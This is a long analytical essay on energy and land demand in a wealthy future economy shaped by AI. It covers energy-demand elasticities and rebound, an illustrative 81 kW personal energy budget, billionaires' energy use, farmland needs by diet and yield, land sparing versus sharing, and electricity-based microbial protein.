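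which means an income elasticity of 1 and a price elasticity of −1. The price has fallen enormously. A million lumen-hours, about what an old 60-watt bulb gives in 1,250 hours, cost around £34,000 in fourteenth-century Britain (in the money of 2000) and £2.15 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. Tsao and co-authors found no sign that even people in the richest countries had had enough light.

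*Long run demand for energy services* (Fouquet, 2014) tracks heating, passenger transport and lighting in Britain over two hundred years. It measures demand for these services, which are what people want from energy, instead of demand for fuel. As Britain grew richer, the income elasticity of each service generally rose to a peak and then declined. Price elasticity followed a similar course, with people becoming more sensitive to price and later less so. New technologies sometimes interrupted the decline by letting poorer people enter the market fully or by offering richer people something the old technology couldn't.

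These findings conflict less than they appear to. Tsao and co-authors fitted one line to data in which the amount of light per person varied by a factor of about 100,000. Demand in the richest countries could be half what that line predicts, and the gap would hardly show. Fouquet allowed the elasticities to change over time, so his results are the better guide to how rich people respond now. Lighting also used only 6.5% of the world's primary energy in 2005. If all energy use had responded to income as light use did, income growth alone would have roughly doubled US energy use per person between 1970 and 2009, unless higher prices had offset it.

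### Rebound

More efficient machines make an energy service cheaper, so people use more of it, which is called the rebound effect. If new cars go twice as far on a litre of petrol, the fuel cost of each kilometre halves. If the price elasticity of driving is −0.3 (an illustrative figure), people then drive 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as far and burn 1.23 ÷ 2 = 62% as much petrol. They save 38% instead of the 50% they would have saved by driving the same distance, so rebound cancels about a quarter of the saving.

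At a price elasticity of −1, rebound cancels the whole saving, as Tsao's result implies it did for light. If demand is more sensitive to price than that, efficiency increases energy use. In Britain since 1800, rebound offset only part of the saving. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*, which draws on Fouquet's data, concludes that efficiency saved energy over the long run, though less than one might expect.

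Rebound should shrink as people come closer to meeting a need, for the same reason that price elasticity does. Someone whose whole house is already warm will mostly use a more efficient boiler to lower their bill, while a poor household that heats one room may use it to heat a second. Efficiency gains in an AI economy would therefore probably save energy on today's comforts, provided that people didn't spend the money they saved on something that uses a lot of energy.

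### Saturation or a pause

Energy demand may be saturating because people who have all the heating, lighting and travel they want spend further income on things that take little energy. Or demand may only be pausing until some new energy-intensive good appears. Before aeroplanes, a careful observer might have concluded that demand for travel was close to its limit.

In *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2022) compares how much power flows through each kilogram of various systems: 0.0002 watts for the Sun, 2 for a human body and about 50 for human society. He concludes that more complex systems use more energy for their mass, that humanity will need more energy per person, and that nations whose use per person is falling "seem likely to fail". A pattern across stars, animals and societies is weak evidence about what people will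 want. It doesn't show that a country suffers when it cuts its energy use by insulating houses, and American incomes kept growing for decades after energy use per person peaked. Even if Chaisson is right that society's energy use must grow, machines in an AI economy could account for all of the growth.

The evidence suggests that energy demand for the things people already buy levels off as they grow rich. Incomes in rich countries have grown a great deal since 1970 with little or no growth in energy use, and recent footprints confirm this. There is much less evidence about goods that are now too expensive for almost anyone to buy. Fouquet's finding that new technologies revived demand is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that growth in demand has only paused.

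The two readings diverge sharply if AI makes energy far cheaper. Suppose that incomes rise tenfold and the price of energy falls a hundredfold. With equal and opposite elasticities, use rises by a factor of 1,000 raised to the power of the income elasticity. Starting from the US level of 9 kW, this gives:

| Elasticities | Power per person | Ten billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 18 kW | 180 TW |
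| 0.35 and −0.35 | 100 kW | 1,000 TW |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 285 kW | 2,850 TW |
| 1 and −1 | 9,000 kW | 90,000 TW |

The top row roughly represents saturation. Elasticities of just 0.35 are enough to reach the generous level of 100 kW. If income growth caused the whole rise in US energy use between 1985 and 2000, the income elasticity was about 0.2, though improving efficiency may have hidden a stronger response. These numbers are not forecasts, because no one has measured elasticities for a hundredfold price cut. Energy is also only part of the cost of a flight or a large house, so if robots made aircraft and houses much cheaper too, people would use more energy than we would predict from the price of energy alone.

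Total US energy use over the next few years won't settle whether demand levels off as people grow rich. It rose by 2% in 2025, faster than the population, but a similar upturn in 2018 reversed the following year. The EIA forecasts a slight dip in 2026, followed by a rise in 2027 to about 1% above the 2025 level, according to figures in Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Energy Demand Dropping in 2026, Rising in 2027* (2026). Growth could also come from data centres that mostly serve businesses, in which case it would be weak evidence of what people want for themselves.

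Better evidence would come from how households spend when energy becomes cheap and stays cheap. If their demand is saturated, the share of income they spend on energy should keep shrinking. If they only lack new ways to use energy, that share should recover once they can afford faster travel or other energy-intensive goods. The very rich can already afford such goods, so their purchases are the closest thing to an early test.

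## An energy budget for a very affluent life

If energy were nearly free, a person could have a share of a mansion, four supersonic trips to the other side of the world each year, a personal aircraft, five robots and a visit to orbit every ten years, using about 80 kW in total. That is nine times what the average American uses, but below the generous level of 100 kW. The estimate adds up the energy use of each item, based on engineering figures where they exist and round assumptions where they don't. It is meant to test whether 100 kW is in fact generous, and is not a forecast. Demand for a few things, above all computing and spaceflight, has no obvious upper limit, and any one of them could take more energy than everything else combined.

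### Extending a trend

A simpler way to guess how much energy people would use is to extend a historical trend. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that energy use per person grew by about 2% a year for centuries until the 1970s, and should have kept growing. He calls this the Henry Adams curve, after the American historian who observed in 1907 that the world's coal power was growing exponentially. Hall blames the end of the trend for slower progress in productivity, health and travel. In an essay for Works in Progress, Benjamin Reinhardt similarly argues that efficiency lets people do the same things with less energy, but doing new things takes more.

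If American energy use per person had kept growing by 2% a year from its 1979 peak of 12 kW, it would have reached about 30 kW by 2025. From today's 9 kW, the same growth would bring it to 100 kW in about 120 years and 1,000 kW in about 240.

The historical data don't show steady 2% growth, though. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), a blog post about the chart behind Hall's claim, puts American energy use at about 4 kW a person for most of the 1800s. Use then tripled by 1979, with long pauses. Growth averaged 1.4% a year from 1897 to 1973 and was slower over any longer period. Hall's curve fits only because he added a constant 2.5 kW to a 2% exponential. When the growing part is 1 kW, for example, 2% growth in that part raises the 3.5 kW total by less than 0.6%. Hall also cut off the bottom of the chart, which hides the constant and makes the rise look steeper.

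Hall's defence is that firewood, the main American fuel until the 1880s, shouldn't count. This is partly reasonable, because open fires waste most of their heat. But we should then exclude wasted heat from the figures for 2000 as well as 1800, and much of the recent decline is a decline in waste. The University of Chicago's *Insights*, a summary of two centuries of US energy data, attributes about half of the 13% fall in use per person since 2005 to more efficient power stations, a change few customers would have noticed.

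In the same data, energy use per person rose only threefold between 1800 and 2019, or 0.5% a year, while the economy grew 25-fold. At 0.5% a year, Americans would need nearly 500 years to reach 100 kW. The extrapolation is not much use if it gives 120 years or 500 depending on the starting date. It also leaves open whether the extra energy would make people better off, since Smil (2011) points out that other wealthy countries do about as well as the United States on half as much.

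### What people might do with cheap energy

*Energy Superabundance* (Vernon and Dourado, 2022) considers how people could use more energy instead of projecting past trends. It defines superabundance as energy use of 40 kW per person, and acknowledges that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. This is about twice the use per person in Iceland (20.5 kW) and Qatar (21.6 kW), the highest in 2019. Both countries have energy-intensive export industries, so their residents' own consumption is lower than these figures suggest.

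Energy would have to become very cheap for people to use this much. Vernon and Dourado cite a long-run price elasticity of −0.572, which means that doubling the supply lowers the price by 70%. If incomes stayed the same, the price would have to fall to about 1/14 of its current level for Americans to go from 9 to 40 kW, and to about 1/67 for them to reach 100 kW.

Vernon and Dourado expect some of the fastest growth in transport. Travel takes up about 1.1 hours a day in very different societies, so when vehicles get faster, people tend to go further instead of saving time. A rocket could fly from Los Angeles to Sydney in about an hour. Vernon and Dourado estimate that this would take 40,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), compared with 2,000 MWh for a Boeing 747. The rocket's methane contains only about 16,000 MWh, so its figure seems to include the energy lost in making methane from electricity, while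 the jet's figure covers only the fuel it burns. On fuel alone, the rocket uses eight or nine times as much energy.

By one estimate, long-distance travel could use as much energy by 2050 as the world now uses for everything. Shared among ten billion people, that is only about 2 kW each.

Cheap energy could also replace scarce materials. Builders can't use most desert sand because its grains are too small and smooth. Heating it until the grains stick together would make it usable, and would take roughly 1 MWh a tonne. Producing all 50 billion tonnes of sand the world uses each year this way would take a third of today's energy supply, but that is only 0.7 kW a person.

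### The budget

Vernon and Dourado don't add up the energy uses they describe. The table gives the total for one very affluent person, converting each MWh a year to 114 watts.

| Item | Calculation | kW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything an average American uses now | 9 kW, plus imports | 10 |
| Large home | 25 kW ÷ 4 people, plus 0.6 kW for construction | 7 |
| Desalinated water | 10 m³ a day × 2.6 kWh ÷ 24 hours | 1 |
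| Supersonic flights | 8 a year × 37.5 MWh × 114 W | 34 |
| Personal aircraft | 165 miles a day × 1 kWh ÷ 24 hours | 7 |
| Robots | 5 × 1 kW | 5 |
| Computing | 14 chips × 0.7 kW | 10 |
| Trip to orbit every ten years | 400 MWh ÷ 10 × 114 W | 5 |
| Making the aircraft and robots | 150 MWh ÷ 10 × 114 W | 2 |
| **Total** | | **81** |

The home is based on Al Gore's, which used 221,000 kWh a year, or 25 kW, according to press reports in 2007. That was twenty times the American household average. The budget divides this energy among four people and gives each of them 250 m² of floor space. Construction at 4 GJ per square metre, spread over 50 years, adds 0.6 kW per person. A well-insulated house of this size would need far less energy, but Vernon and Dourado ask why anyone would insulate if electricity were nearly free.

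Desalination takes 10 kWh per 1,000 gallons, or 2.6 kWh per cubic metre. Ten cubic metres a day, which would take an average of 1.1 kW to desalinate, would put a centimetre of water on a 1,000 m² garden. That should be enough for the lush lawns outside Las Vegas that Matt Yglesias imagines in *The case for more energy*. The energy needed depends more on how people get the water than on how much they use, since condensing the same amount from the air would take about 70 times as much, or 77 kW.

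Flights use the most energy and involve the most guesswork. If a 747 carries 400 people, its 2,000 MWh of fuel comes to 5 MWh each. This budget assumes that a supersonic aircraft burns three times as much fuel per passenger, and that making the fuel takes 2.5 times the energy it contains, as the rocket figures imply. Each flight then takes 5 × 3 × 2.5 = 37.5 MWh a person. Ordinary jets on the same synthetic fuel would cut the energy for flights from 34 to 11 kW.

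The personal aircraft flies at 150 miles an hour for the usual 1.1 hours a day. Vernon and Dourado describe an electric commuter plane that would carry each passenger 5.55 miles per kWh when full. A small aircraft that takes off vertically with one person aboard would get far fewer miles per kWh, so the budget allows 1.

The figure for orbital trips is based on the 40,000 MWh rocket and assumes that it carries 100 passengers. The last row covers two tonnes of aircraft and robots per person, replaced every ten years. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes 14 to 16 MWh, according to Works in Progress, and the budget includes five times that for each tonne of finished machine.

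### Services that need robots

Some wants depend more on cheap labour than on cheap energy. The researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of a nanny for every child, day and night, in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take more than four people per child, each working 40 hours. A few rich families can pay for that, but most never could. If incomes are roughly equal, a parent has to work about an hour to buy an hour of someone else's time.

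A robot nanny could work all week, and Shulman expects it to teach better than almost any human and to have medical skills for emergencies. Robots could presumably also cook, garden and nurse for each household around the clock. We can't infer demand for such services from past energy use, because labour made them expensive.

Robots might not need much power. Shulman's benchmark is the human body, which uses about 100 watts, including 20 for the brain. The budget allows each robot ten times as much as a body, or 1 kW, so a family of four could run 20 robots on 20 kW.

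The budget uses present hardware for computing. Shulman considers Nvidia's H100 chip close to a human brain in raw computing power, though with less memory. The chip is rated at up to 700 watts, or 35 times what the brain uses. Ten kilowatts would run 14 of these chips continuously, or 500 brain equivalents if computers became as energy-efficient as brains.

### How much room the total leaves

The total of 81 kW is twice Vernon and Dourado's threshold and 19 kW below the generous level. Ten billion people living this way would use 810 TW. Some assumptions push the total up. For instance, the first row includes today's petrol cars and the heat that power stations waste, and it partly duplicates the home and the personal aircraft. However, the total is based on food grown in sunlight, and growing staple crops under lamps could add a great deal.

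A budget like this can also be too low because we fail to imagine future uses of energy. Nobody in 1900 would have included air conditioning or data centres. We can partly check for such omissions by looking at how people who can already buy almost anything use energy.

### What the very rich use

Bento and colleagues estimated how final energy use varies among 6.1 billion people. About 100 million use more than 300 GJ a year, or 9.5 kW. They make up 1.7% of the sample and use a third of its energy, averaging about 32 kW each. The top 9 million, about one person in 700, use more than 2,000 GJ a year, or 63 kW. The budget would therefore give everyone roughly the energy use of today's richest one in a thousand. The highest group in the sample, about 145,000 people, averages 590 kW each.

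These estimates are calculated from incomes rather than measured energy use. Bento and colleagues assumed that above a certain income level, energy use rises by 1.1% for each 1% increase in income. They had some basis for this, since richer households in an earlier study used a larger share of their energy for transport and leisure. But because the increase is assumed, their results can't show whether demand keeps rising among the very rich.

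Metered data suggest that most of the growth occurs outside the home. Among 8.6 million gas-heated American households in 2011, the 1% that used the most electricity averaged 34,000 kWh a year, or 3.9 kW. That is less than five times the average for the bottom 90%.

More direct evidence comes from a 2021 study of 20 billionaires' carbon emissions, which Bento and colleagues converted into energy. The billionaires averaged 121,000 GJ a year, or 3.8 megawatts (MW):

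| Use | GJ a year | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes | 4,000 | 0.13 MW |
| Yachts | 77,000 | 2.4 MW |
| Private jets and other transport | 40,000 | 1.3 MW |

Their homes account for only 3% of the total. People who have all the floor space they want evidently find other uses for energy, mostly moving large vehicles. This counts against the idea that energy demand is close to saturation, at least for people this rich.

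Billionaires' energy use depends on taste as well as wealth. Roman Abramovich used 460,000 GJ in a year, or nearly 15 MW, while Michael Bloomberg and Elon Musk, both richer, used about 1 MW each. Yachts also carry guests and crew, so attributing all of their fuel to the owner overstates what one person needs. If robots crewed the average billionaire's yachts and a dozen people shared them equally, each person would account for about 200 kW, still twice the generous level. A hundred kilowatts per person would support a life that almost anyone would call luxurious, but it wouldn't be enough for everyone to have a superyacht.

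### Wants without a ceiling

Most items in the budget have a natural limit, such as the hours in a day, though that limit may be high. For example, someone who spent the usual 1.1 hours of daily travel time flying at twice the speed of sound would use about 300 kW.

Computing has no such limit, because it doesn't need anyone's attention. A person could have any number of AI systems designing medicines, writing films or simulating worlds while they slept. If people paid a fixed price for unlimited computing, as Reinhardt imagines, they would have no financial reason to stop. More efficient chips might not reduce energy use much if people responded by running more of them. Shulman calculates that a million watts could support 50,000 brain equivalents, and one person could conceivably want to use them all.

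Spaceflight does require people to be present, but the energy per trip can rise almost without limit. A few changes to the budget show how easily one item can swamp the others:

| Change | That item alone | New total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit orbit every year | 46 kW | 122 kW |
| Fly supersonic to the other side of the world every month | 103 kW | 150 kW |
| Make the original four return trips by rocket | 365 kW | 412 kW |
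| Run 50,000 brain equivalents | 1,000 kW | 1,071 kW |

If each rocket carried 400 passengers instead of 100, the four return trips would take 91 kW, and the total would be 138 kW.

Leaving the solar system would take vastly more. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so accelerating ten tonnes of ship and passenger to a tenth of the speed of light takes

½ × 10,000 kg × (3 × 10^7 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^18 joules,

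even with a perfect engine and no fuel left over to slow down. Spread over an 80-year life, that is 1.8 billion watts, or 18,000 times the generous level.

A small minority who wanted such things could raise the average sharply. If one person in a hundred used 10 MW for computing, the average would rise by 100 kW, more than the entire budget. An allowance of 100 kW a person is generous for what people do with their own bodies and time. But if such computing counts as human use, which is debatable, 100 kW can't be an upper limit on what people might want.

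## How much land farming needs

Feeding ten billion people could take as little as 5% of the Earth's ice-free land or more than 80% of it. Most of the difference comes from beef. The energy budget for an affluent life assumed that food is grown in sunlight, which uses little of the energy counted in that budget but a lot of land. If people ate no animal products and farmers everywhere got good yields, gardens and wild nature could easily cover more land than farms.

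### How people use land now

The FAO's land categories for 2023 add up to 130 million km², close to the Earth's ice-free land area. The table splits cropland using shares from Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) and takes its figure for towns from UN DESA.

| Use | Million km² | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasture | 32 | 25% |
| Crops for people | 8 | 6% |
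| Crops for animals | 6 | 5% |
| Crops for biofuel, textiles and other uses | 2 | 1% |
| Forest | 40.5 | 31% |
| Towns | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Deserts, other barren land and the rest | 41 | 32% |

Pasture and feed crops take up about 80% of farmland, but meat, dairy and farmed fish provide only 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein. The pasture figure is the least certain in the table, because it's hard to decide how much thinly grazed rangeland to include.

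According to FAO's *More food, longer supply chains and new vulnerabilities* (2026), agricultural output rose by 62% between 2000 and 2024 while farmland shrank by 2%. All of the decline was in pasture; cropland grew by 5% between 2001 and 2023, mostly in Africa.

### From calories to square metres

For a single food,

land per person = calories eaten in a year ÷ (crop calories per m² × share of them that ends up in the food).

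At world average yields, a square metre of wheat supplies about 700 kilocalories (kcal) of bread a year. Someone eating only bread, at 2,200 kcal a day, would need about 1,100 m².

Beef cattle turn about 2% of the calories they eat into meat, according to Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021). If the bread eater replaced 100 kcal of bread a day with beef from cattle fed on the same wheat, the beef would need 50 times as much land as the bread, or about 2,600 m², which is more than twice what the rest of the diet needs.

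Most cattle eat a lot of grass, so it is better to measure land use directly. Poore and Nemecek (2018), in *Reducing food’s environmental impacts through producers and consumers*, combined 570 studies covering about 38,700 farms in 119 countries. The 40 products they studied supply roughly 90% of the world's protein and calories. They weighted each observation by the share of production it represents, included fallow periods, and split land between a crop and its by-products, such as straw, according to their value.

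The table applies their average land use to a diet of about 2,200 kcal a day. The amounts are illustrative.

| Food | Amount a day | Land per unit | Land per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | 1,200 kcal | 1.4 m² per 1,000 kcal | 613 m² |
| Beef | 5 g of protein (about 25 g of meat) | 164 m² per 100 g of protein | 2,993 m² |
| Milk | 0.25 litres | 8.9 m² per litre | 812 m² |
| Chicken | 8 g of protein | 7.1 m² per 100 g of protein | 207 m² |
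| Peas | 10 g of protein | 3.4 m² per 100 g of protein | 124 m² |
| Rapeseed oil | 30 ml | 11 m² per litre | 120 m² |
| Cabbage and similar | 300 g | 0.6 m² per kg | 66 m² |
| Apples | 200 g | 0.6 m² per kg | 44 m² |
| Sugar | 30 g | 1.8 m² per kg | 20 m² |
| **Total** | | | **5,000 m²** |

Beef and milk supply about a tenth of the calories but use three-quarters of the land. A matchbox-sized daily portion of beef needs almost five times as much land as the bread. The total is not far below the 5,900 m² of farmland the average person uses now. It leaves out food thrown away at home, because Poore and Nemecek's figures cover food only as far as the shop.

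### Farming without animals

If the same person replaced the meat with peas and the milk with soy milk, the total would fall by 76%, from 5,000 to 1,200 m². Poore and Nemecek estimate that a global diet without animal products would also have cut the land used for food in 2010 by 76%, or 3.1 billion hectares (31 million km²), leaving about 1 billion hectares. Their estimate of the reduction ranges from 2.8 to 3.3 billion hectares, depending on how efficiently the farms growing the additional protein crops use land. The two percentages match exactly only by chance, because the amounts in the one-person example are illustrative.

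Arable land would shrink by only 19%, because people would eat more crops directly, offsetting much of the saving in animal feed. Most of the freed land would be pasture, and about two-thirds of pasture is unsuitable for crops. That land could still return to forest or grassland, or hold solar panels, so using it for grazing means giving up those uses.

The estimate assumes that everyone changes their diet, which is unlikely if AI makes them rich enough to eat whatever they like. It also requires farmers to change what they grow. Feed grain can't replace meat on its own because cereals lack some of the amino acids in a complete protein, so people would need more beans, peas and soy, as well as vitamin B12 supplements.

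Poore and Nemecek also modelled a smaller change, in which people ate half as much of each animal product and stopped buying from producers with above-median greenhouse gas emissions. This achieved two-thirds of the land saving because low-yield ranching takes up so much land. The quarter of beef-herd producers with the highest impact occupy 9.5 million km², about a fifth of the world's farmland.

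### Closing yield gaps

A yield gap is the difference between what a field produces and what it could produce with good methods in the same soil and climate. Researchers estimate what the field could produce either by simulating a well-managed crop or by looking at the best real farms. *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends* (2024), for example, uses the 95th percentile of yields observed under similar conditions.

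*Global cropland could be almost halved* (Schneider, Zabel and colleagues, 2022) takes the first approach for 15 crops that cover 70% of the world's cropland. It simulates yields with ideal sowing, fertiliser and pest control, and assumes that farmers close 80% of the yield gap without expanding irrigation. Farmers could then grow today's harvest on 37% less cropland if they took good and bad fields out of production alike, or 48% less if they concentrated each crop on the best land within each region. The study leaves out some costs, including research and investment.

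Some regions could raise their crop yields much more than others. *Closing Yield Gaps* (2015) reports that northern and western Europe have almost reached their potential, while Africa and eastern Europe produce less than 40% of theirs. Even where yields could rise, the last gains can increase emissions. Poore and Nemecek found that halving land use on low-emission barley farms in northern Europe can multiply greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram of grain by 2.5.

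The table shows how much land ten billion people would need under various assumptions. Every row except the second covers food only. The last row applies Schneider and colleagues' percentages to a diet without animal products, although they calculated those percentages for today's mix of crops.

| Diet and yields | Land per person | Ten billion people | Share of ice-free land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
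| Example diet with three times the meat | 11,300 m² | 113 million km² | 87% |
| Present average, all farmland | 5,900 m² | 59 million km² | 45% |
| Example diet | 5,000 m² | 50 million km² | 38% |
| Example diet with chicken instead of beef | 2,100 m² | 21 million km² | 16% |
| No animal products | 1,200 m² | 12 million km² | 9% |
| No animal products, 80% of yield gaps closed | 630–760 m² | 6–8 million km² | 5–6% |

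Americans eat three times as much meat as the world average, so the first row is a rough guess at how much land an affluent world would need for farming if ranching stayed as it is. That is impossible in practice, since it would take more land than all of today's farms and forests combined. Better ranching would greatly reduce the land needed. The most land-efficient tenth of beef-herd production uses no more than 42 m² per 100 g of protein, about a quarter of the average. At that rate, three times as much beef would take less land than the original amount does now.

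### What automation might add

Robots could give every field the attention that only well-run farms get now. The nearest evidence comes from programmes that used human advisers to improve management. *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In China, 21 million smallholders received advice tailored to their area, and average yields of maize, rice and wheat rose by more than 10% in ten years while nitrogen pollution fell by about 16%. In Ghana, better harvesting, pruning, drainage and fertilising tripled smallholders' oil palm yields in three years. Yields on plantations, which were presumably already better run, rose by about 60%.

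These results suggest that better management alone can close a good part of the gap, especially on poorly managed farms. They don't show that robots would close the gap as well as people do. The programmes in Ghana and elsewhere in Africa also supplied fertiliser or encouraged its use, and a robot can't make up for a lack of fertiliser.

Automation might help more by keeping fields in use. Poore and Nemecek attribute 40% of the variation in land use per calorie of crops to how long fields lie fallow and how many harvests they give a year. A machine that could harvest one crop and sow the next on the same day would save land even if neither crop yielded more.

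Recent trends give no sign of such a jump. The FAO says that growth in agricultural productivity has fallen below 0.5% a year, the slowest in six decades, and blames climate change, new pests and cuts to public research.

### Land sparing and land sharing

Farming can make room for wildlife in two ways. Under land sparing, farmers get high yields from a small area and leave the rest wild. Under land sharing, they use fewer chemicals and keep more hedges and trees, but need more land for the same harvest. Organic farming, for example, typically lowers yields by at least 19–25%.

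Which is better for a species depends on how quickly its numbers fall as yields rise. Suppose a region has to produce half of what it could if farmers worked all of it at maximum yield. Sparing would mean farming half the land at maximum yield, and sharing would mean farming all of it at half that yield. A forest bird (with invented numbers) has 100 pairs per km² in untouched forest, 20 on half-yield farms and 5 on high-yield farms. Then

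- sparing: ½ × 100 + ½ × 5 = 52.5 pairs per km²
- sharing: 20 pairs per km²

If the gentler farms supported 80 pairs instead of 20, sharing would be the better choice. Which choice is better overall depends on whether most species are more like the bird with 20 pairs or the one with 80.

Field researchers compare land sparing with land sharing by counting each species in natural habitat and on farms with a range of yields, then calculating its total population under each plan for the same amount of food. Balmford and colleagues gathered results for 1,766 species of birds, trees, beetles and other groups on five continents. Most would have their largest populations under sparing, because even low-yield farming drives them out. The advantage was greater for threatened species and those with small ranges.

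Some species prefer farms. *Conserving the Birds of Uganda's Banana-Coffee Arc* found that most bird species that lose from farming did better under land sparing, while most that benefit from it did better under land sharing. More species lost than benefited. In Europe, where many wild species live on traditional farmland, the best plans keep some low-yield farms and make room for them by raising yields on most of the others.

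Other studies have reached more mixed conclusions. Balmford and colleagues reject these studies for counting species instead of individuals, leaving out natural habitat or high-yield farms, or comparing plans that produce different amounts of food. Balmford and colleagues advocate sparing and are applying their own criteria, but the criteria are sensible. A landscape that produces less food looks better for wildlife only if we ignore the land needed elsewhere to make up the shortfall.

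High-yield farming can also cause harm through pollution outside the farm or poor treatment of livestock. In *Why a nuanced, pragmatic focus on yields is essential*, a reply to critics, Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025) agree that many current high-yield practices need to be improved or replaced.

### When higher yields spread farming

Higher yields spare land only if people leave the freed land alone. But they can also make farming more profitable, which gives farmers a reason to clear more land. Villoria (2026) explains in *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land* that the outcome depends on why yields rise and how buyers respond. Better technology lowers the cost of food, while adding more fertiliser or labour usually raises it.

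Suppose new technology doubles yields and halves the price of food. With a price elasticity of −0.2, people buy 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as much, so farmland shrinks by 43% instead of 50%. With an elasticity of −1.2, they buy 2.3 times as much, and farmland grows by 15%. Staple foods are closer to the first case, because there is a limit to how much people can eat.

A region can face elastic demand even if the world doesn't. When ranchers on the edge of the Amazon sell to the world market, their extra output hardly lowers the price, so cheaper production mostly raises their profit on each hectare they clear. *The infectious disease trap of animal agriculture* reports that, for this reason, more intensive beef production has led to further deforestation in South America.

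Balmford and colleagues reviewed mixed evidence, but in most studies higher yields save some land, though less than they would if demand stayed fixed. Farmland rarely grows as a result, and this rebound is stronger for cash crops than for staples. In Malawi, forest clearing slowed among farmers who got help to grow more maize, but not among those who got help with tobacco. In northern Argentina, investment in soy raised yields while deforestation fell.

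Two of the field studies, in Ghana and India, allow a direct comparison between land sparing and land sharing. Sparing remained better for wildlife unless rebound cancelled more than about 70% of the land saving.

Governments can make habitat loss less likely by tying help for farmers to habitat protection. On the Philippine island of Palawan, irrigation for lowland rice drew upland farmers to work in the valleys, which slowed forest clearance in the hills. Technical support for smallholders in the eastern Amazon doubled their incomes and cut clearance by 80%.

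An AI economy would need such measures more than today's economy does. Robots could expand farmland without raising yields, by making it profitable to farm poor land where the crop is now worth less than the wages needed to grow it. If people became much richer, demand for beef could grow even if demand for staples did not.

### Homes, gardens and wild nature

People also want land that produces no food. Buildings and roads would take only about 1% of all land, even at the rich-country rate. But if each person had a 1,000 m² garden, as in the affluent energy budget, the gardens would cover 10 million km², more than all the farms in the last row of the diet table. Much recreation could take place in gardens or on wild land, so it need not add a lot to the total.

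Conserving wild nature could take five to six times as much land as efficient farming without animals. Governments have agreed to aim to conserve 30% of the world's land by 2030, which is about 39 million km², or 3,900 m² per person for ten billion people. Keeping all of today's forests would take slightly more.

Farms can shrink as yields rise, and would shrink further if people ate [food from microbes, cell culture or indoor farms]. Wild land has no equivalent of rising yields, so a smaller forest holds fewer animals and less carbon. Demand for wild land may well grow as people get richer and have more free time, though people also benefit from forests they never visit. Poore and Nemecek estimate that if natural vegetation regrew on the land freed by a diet without animal products, it would remove about 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year for a century.

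Some of this land arguably shouldn't count towards the human fraction, because people may protect wild species for the species' own sake. Either way, the AI economy couldn't use it.

The location of land matters as much as the area. Governments could meet a target of protecting 30% of land largely with deserts and mountains, yet save few of the species most at risk. Nearly half of the world's forest is in the tropics, according to UN-REDD, a UN programme on deforestation. Protecting one place can also move the damage to another. After China banned logging in its natural forests in 1997, its timber imports rose by 15%, many of them from tropical regions with more species.

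For the same reason, people could keep 40% of the Earth's land and still lose most of what they value, if the AI economy took the coasts, river valleys and rainforests. The AI economy might not need those places, since solar collectors work well in deserts. *Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity* illustrates how much location can matter. In its model, spreading new habitat evenly, instead of putting it where wildlife would benefit most, roughly halves the gain in biodiversity.

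## Food made with little farmland and much electricity

Factories and indoor farms could feed one person from about 185 m² of solar panels, while a vegan diet of ordinary crops takes 1,200 m² of fields. But at today's efficiencies, making the food would take about 2.1 kW of electricity per person, so feeding ten billion people this way would use as much power as the world now uses for everything. More than three-quarters of that electricity would go into making starch. Livestock, which occupies most farmland, mainly provides protein and fat, and these would take much less electricity to make.

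### Why crops capture so little sunlight

Suppose 1,000 units of solar energy fall on a wheat field. About half arrive at wavelengths that plants can't use, and the leaves reflect some of the rest or let it through. Before making any carbohydrate, the plant loses at least two-thirds of the energy that reaches its photosynthetic machinery. It then burns part of the carbohydrate to stay alive and puts part into roots and straw. *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* (Lovat, Noor and Milo, 2025) gives a theoretical maximum of about 40 units for wheat and similar crops.

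Real fields turn a far smaller share of sunlight into food. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021) give the average wheat yield as 1,390 kcal, or 1.6 kWh, per square metre a year in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*. The same area receives roughly 1,750 kWh of sunlight in that time, so less than one unit in 1,000 ends up in the grain, partly because crops cover the ground for only part of the year. For sugar beet, the staple with the highest calorie yield, the figure is about three units in 1,000.

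### From solar panels to protein

Leger and colleagues calculated how much food bacteria could produce with the same sunlight. A solar farm powers electrolysis, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The bacteria get their energy from the hydrogen and their carbon from carbon dioxide that machines extract from the air. A factory then breaks the cells open and filters out the protein.

| Step | Efficiency | Units left from 1,000 |
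| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar farm generates electricity | 4.9% | 49 |
| Factory and carbon capture take their share | 66% | 32 |
| Electrolysis makes hydrogen | 70% | 23 |
| Bacteria grow | 32% | 7 |
| Filter keeps only the protein | 55% | 4 |

The first step's 4.9% efficiency is the median for 628 real solar farms. It is lower than the panels' own efficiency of about 20% because solar farms leave around half the ground uncovered, so that panels don't shade each other, and lose more energy to heat, dust and electrical equipment.

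Four units is only slightly more than sugar beet stores, but all four are protein. Soybeans, which yield more protein per hectare than any other staple crop, store only about 0.3 units as protein. In a sunny place, a hectare of panels could supply 15 tonnes of protein a year, enough for more than 500 people eating 80 g a day, compared with 40 people for a hectare of soybeans.

These efficiencies imply that a kilogram of protein takes about 57 kWh of electricity. This excludes the energy needed to build the factory, and the growth figures come from laboratories. But the process could improve a lot. In a thermodynamic model by Wise and colleagues, summarised in *Electrobiotechnology Towards Sustainable Bioeconomy*, the best metabolic pathway needs about 18 kWh (64 MJ) per kilogram of amino acids.

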